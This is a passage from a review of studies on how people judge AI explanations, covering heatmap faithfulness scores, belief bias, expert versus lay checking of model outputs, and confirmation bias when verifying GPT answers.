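Han and colleagues asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to judge image classifiers as if advising an organisation on whether to use them. For each image, participants first gave their own classification, then saw a heatmap for the model's prediction and a score for how faithful the heatmap was. The heatmap highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants saw all four combinations in each of three tasks, and rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate.

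The tasks differed in who had the relevant knowledge:

- For male and female monarch butterflies, the researchers taught the students that males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins. They didn't teach the doctors, so the students were the experts.
- For monarch and viceroy butterflies, they taught both groups that viceroys have a line across the hindwings, so everyone was an expert.
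- For chest x-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung, they taught neither group. The doctors were experts from their medical training.

The students were experts in one task and the doctors in another, so a difference between experts and lay readers that is consistent across tasks is unlikely to come from other differences between students and doctors. The table shows how many points each change added to the average rating, and an asterisk marks differences the paper reports as significant.

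| Change | Butterfly sex, lay (doctors) | Butterfly sex, expert (students) | X-rays, lay (students) | X-rays, expert (doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant heatmap, high score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant heatmap, low score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High instead of low score, relevant heatmap | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant heatmap | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

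Experts' ratings depended strongly on whether the heatmap matched what they knew. When both groups were experts, this was true of both. Lay readers' ratings tended to rise with the faithfulness score, but only one of the four comparisons was significant. The paper gives its significance threshold, corrected for 36 tests, as 0.0001. This must be a mistake, since 0.05 ÷ 36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks fit the larger figure.

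The ratings only partly support Han and colleagues' conclusion that lay readers rightly focus on faithfulness while experts are biased by their knowledge. A heatmap with a high faithfulness score should count in the model's favour if it is relevant and against it if not. Readers should ignore a heatmap with a low score, because it is no guide to the model. Doctors judging x-rays did this to some extent, since a relevant heatmap raised their ratings by 1.81 points when the score was high and 1.11 when it was low. But the second figure should have been close to zero, so heatmaps that matched the doctors' knowledge did mislead them.

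The only significant result for lay readers was that they preferred models with a high score when the heatmap was irrelevant. This was a mistake, because the high score then meant that the model really did rely on the wrong part of the image. Nobody had taught them which part mattered, so they couldn't have known this. One student wrote of the x-rays, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". People who don't know the subject can learn from a faithful explanation what a model used, but not whether it should have used it.

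The main limitation is that Han and colleagues assigned the faithfulness scores themselves, after inventing the models and drawing the heatmaps. The experiment therefore shows how people use a faithfulness label, but not whether they can recognise a faithful explanation without one. Real readers seldom get such a label, and the usual automatic scores often conflict. The score described to participants is also closer to fidelity, since it is the share of slightly altered inputs on which a simple stand-in gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. The study also didn't measure whether participants caught errors, only whether they would recommend a model.

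### Comparing an explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of why a match with prior knowledge matters so much. They propose that people start by assuming a model will decide as they would. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose explanation it resembles most. For heatmaps, the account is:

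belief after the heatmap ∝ belief before × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The belief is the probability that the model gave a particular label. Similarity is 1 if the heatmap matches what the person would have highlighted for that label, and lower otherwise. λ sets how quickly the belief in a label falls as similarity decreases. Scaling the results across all labels makes them add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose a picture contains both a toaster and a quill, and people think there is a 73% chance that the model answered "toaster" and a 27% chance that it answered "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.4 to what they would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. If λ is 5, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4. Their estimate of the chance of "quill" then rises from 27% to 73%. If the right answer is "toaster", the heatmap has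 helped them foresee an error.

To test the account, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and an image classifier that was wrong on 59 of them. For each photograph, one group of 41 people saw two labels, one of them correct, and guessed which the model had chosen. Another 46 people made the same guess with a heatmap. Separate groups outlined the parts of each photograph that they thought mattered for each label, which showed the researchers what explanations people would have given.

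Without heatmaps, people guessed 73% of the time that the model had chosen the right label. Heatmaps raised the share of the model's errors that people foresaw by 14 percentage points, but made people's guesses about 3 points less accurate when the model was right. This is a fairly good result for heatmaps because the gain was much larger than the loss, although people had only two labels to choose between and one of them was the model's actual mistake.

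The account predicted people's guesses well, with a correlation of 0.86 across photographs. Part of that accuracy comes from people's starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured. The full account still predicted guesses significantly better than the starting beliefs alone, in a comparison the researchers had registered in advance.

The formula has no term for faithfulness. If an unfaithful heatmap had highlighted the toaster, with the two similarities reversed, the chance of "toaster" would have risen from 73% to 95%. The comparison that helps people notice odd reasoning therefore also leads them to accept familiar reasoning that the model didn't use. Yang and colleagues didn't test this case directly, but it is consistent with the finding that experts gave credit to relevant heatmaps with low faithfulness scores.

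The account may also explain why people sometimes ignore a strange heatmap. If the heatmap resembles neither of the explanations they would have given, both similarities are about equally low and their belief hardly changes. For example, when people guessed ages using heatmaps that highlighted the edge of the picture, the heatmaps gave them no particular reason to prefer another age.

### When the model doesn't reason as people expect

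People who assume a model thinks as they do will predict a good model's answers fairly well without learning anything from its explanations. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this distorts many tests of explanations. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument concluding that no birds can fly than an equally valid one concluding that no cats can fly.

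González and colleagues had 123 crowdworkers predict which words two language models would pick from a passage to answer a question. One model was reasonably competent. The other, which they had trained to be bad, picked the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. For example, it would search for "recorded" instead of a date when asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. Some people also saw the ten words that an attribution method ranked as most important. The table shows how often people predicted each model's answer.

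| Shown | Competent model | Last-word model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 45% | 16% |
| Saliency | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

When asked to predict the last-word model's answers without highlighting, people gave the right answer to the question 48% of the time. They never worked out the model's simple rule, even though they saw its real answer after each attempt. Highlighting helped a great deal, but people could see it while making their predictions, so it may have given away some answers.

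Integrated Gradients looked better than Saliency in the usual kind of test, with a competent model, and worse when people could not rely on their own beliefs. There was a similar reversal in a second experiment, in which 48 people compared highlighting from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one was the last-word model, they were right 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with Saliency. When both models were fairly sensible but one was about 20 points worse on a standard accuracy measure, they were right 52% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is close to guessing, and 85% with Saliency.

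In about half of the comments on Integrated Gradients in that harder comparison, people complained that the highlighted words seemed irrelevant. González and colleagues note that the method might still describe the models more faithfully, but they didn't measure this. If it does, this would be a case of crowdworkers doing worse with the more faithful explanation because it didn't look like reasoning they would recognise.

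### What subject knowledge adds

Subject knowledge helps most directly by letting people recognise a wrong answer without any explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

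*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that those with more training were much less likely to follow bad AI advice. Its estimate of the difference (an odds ratio of 0.09) is probably too uncertain to show how much training helps.

Neither study tested explanations, but *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) did, using bird identification. A short test sorted 136 people into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. For each of 12 birds, people gave their own answer, saw a model's answer with an explanation, and could then change theirs. The model was wrong half the time. For some people the explanation was a written description of the bird, and for others it was the three most similar pictures,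 ranked using the model's internal features.

Experts were better than non-experts at keeping a right answer when the model disagreed. When shown pictures, experts kept their right answer in 57% of cases where most of the pictures showed a different species from the one the model had wrongly named, but in only 29% where all three showed the species it had named. A consistent set of pictures evidently persuaded experts who had already identified the bird correctly. With written descriptions, experts did about equally well whether or not the description contained a factual error.

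Morrison and colleagues call the mismatched pictures "incorrect" explanations, but they weren't necessarily less faithful, since the software chose all the pictures the same way. A mismatch could reflect real confusion in the model, but it could also show people the right answer. For example, when the model mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, all three pictures were of Tennessee warblers. The pictures showed the right species in roughly 60% of the mismatched cases where the model was wrong, so part of the experts' advantage may have come from recognising the bird in them.

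Familiarity with the material also changes how people respond to explanations. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people explanations for a model that read handwritten digits. People's response times and their ratings of the system's correctness and helpfulness differed greatly between familiar numerals and those of Kannada, an Indian script. Bad explanations may also damage the knowledge people need to check a model's reasoning. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations left people worse at the task even after the AI was removed.

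Experts who notice an error don't always act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a panel of three AI agents that rates teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. Given one planted error and one correct rating, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time (d′ of about 1.0). They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. However, they rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's.

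### Researching an answer after seeing it

People who lack subject knowledge can look things up, but they may already have a belief to defend before they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) of people checking a model that they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

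In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and could then revise their answers. Half first read arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, still below the model's 75%.

People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had originally been wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they were right in about 82% of the other cases, for a d′ of roughly 0.6. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly raise overall accuracy (73% compared with 69%), but it helped when the model was wrong.

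The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes per question. They first saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

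People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that confirming any claim in the model's reasoning made people more confident. That is plausible, because a wrong answer can rest on several true statements and one false one.

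The study doesn't fully establish this, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where an honest search turns up misleading evidence. The best comparison would be with people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer, but only ten people did so. Their average accuracy was 73%, so seeing the answer doesn't seem to have helped or harmed accuracy much. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

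Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference to the results. This is weak evidence against the value of expertise, because participants only reported whether they had any such experience, and few of the questions would have been in any one person's field.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more hopeful study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people in that study did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

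### Attitudes to AI

People also differ in how readily they believe a machine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. They had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier.

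Sceptics caught more errors than people with favourable attitudes, but also rejected more correct figures. Sceptics were still more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Sceptics may have been more accurate just because they flagged more figures as wrong. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so flagging more of them would tend to raise accuracy even if sceptics were no better at spotting errors. The result is also a correlation, so people's attitudes may reflect something else about them, such as how carefully they read.

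Detection rates varied more with the subject knowledge an error required than with people's attitudes. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. In one table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's correct figure, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A sceptic without that knowledge would be more likely to reject the correct figure.

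The AI in this experiment gave no explanations, so Beck and colleagues can't show whether an explanation would have changed the sceptics' minds or given the more trusting participants a reason to look again.

### Knowledge of AI and practice in checking

The effect of knowing about AI is harder to isolate. Most of the clinicians who saw heatmaps from a biased diagnostic model didn't know that such bias was possible, which may be why they didn't recognise it. But general familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough. Levy and colleagues found that neither a technical background nor frequent use of AI helped people work out which step in a trace had mattered. The clinicians lacked the more specific knowledge that a model can rely on an irrelevant feature and still be right much of the time. None of these experiments compared participants who were taught this with participants who weren't, so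 we don't know how much it would help.

The evidence that practice helps is better, at least when people learn whether they were right. In the experiment with the last-word model, people who saw highlighting became more accurate at predicting the models after about 15 examples, while people without highlighting didn't improve. González and colleagues excluded each person's first 15 examples from the results in the table above. In many studies of explanations, each person sees fewer than 15 cases, so the results may underestimate how well practised readers could do.

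The crowdworkers saw the model's real answer after every attempt, which let them learn how the highlighting related to its behaviour. People who check a model's work in an ordinary job often don't find out which errors they missed. Without that feedback, they might check hundreds of answers and become more confident but no better at catching errors.
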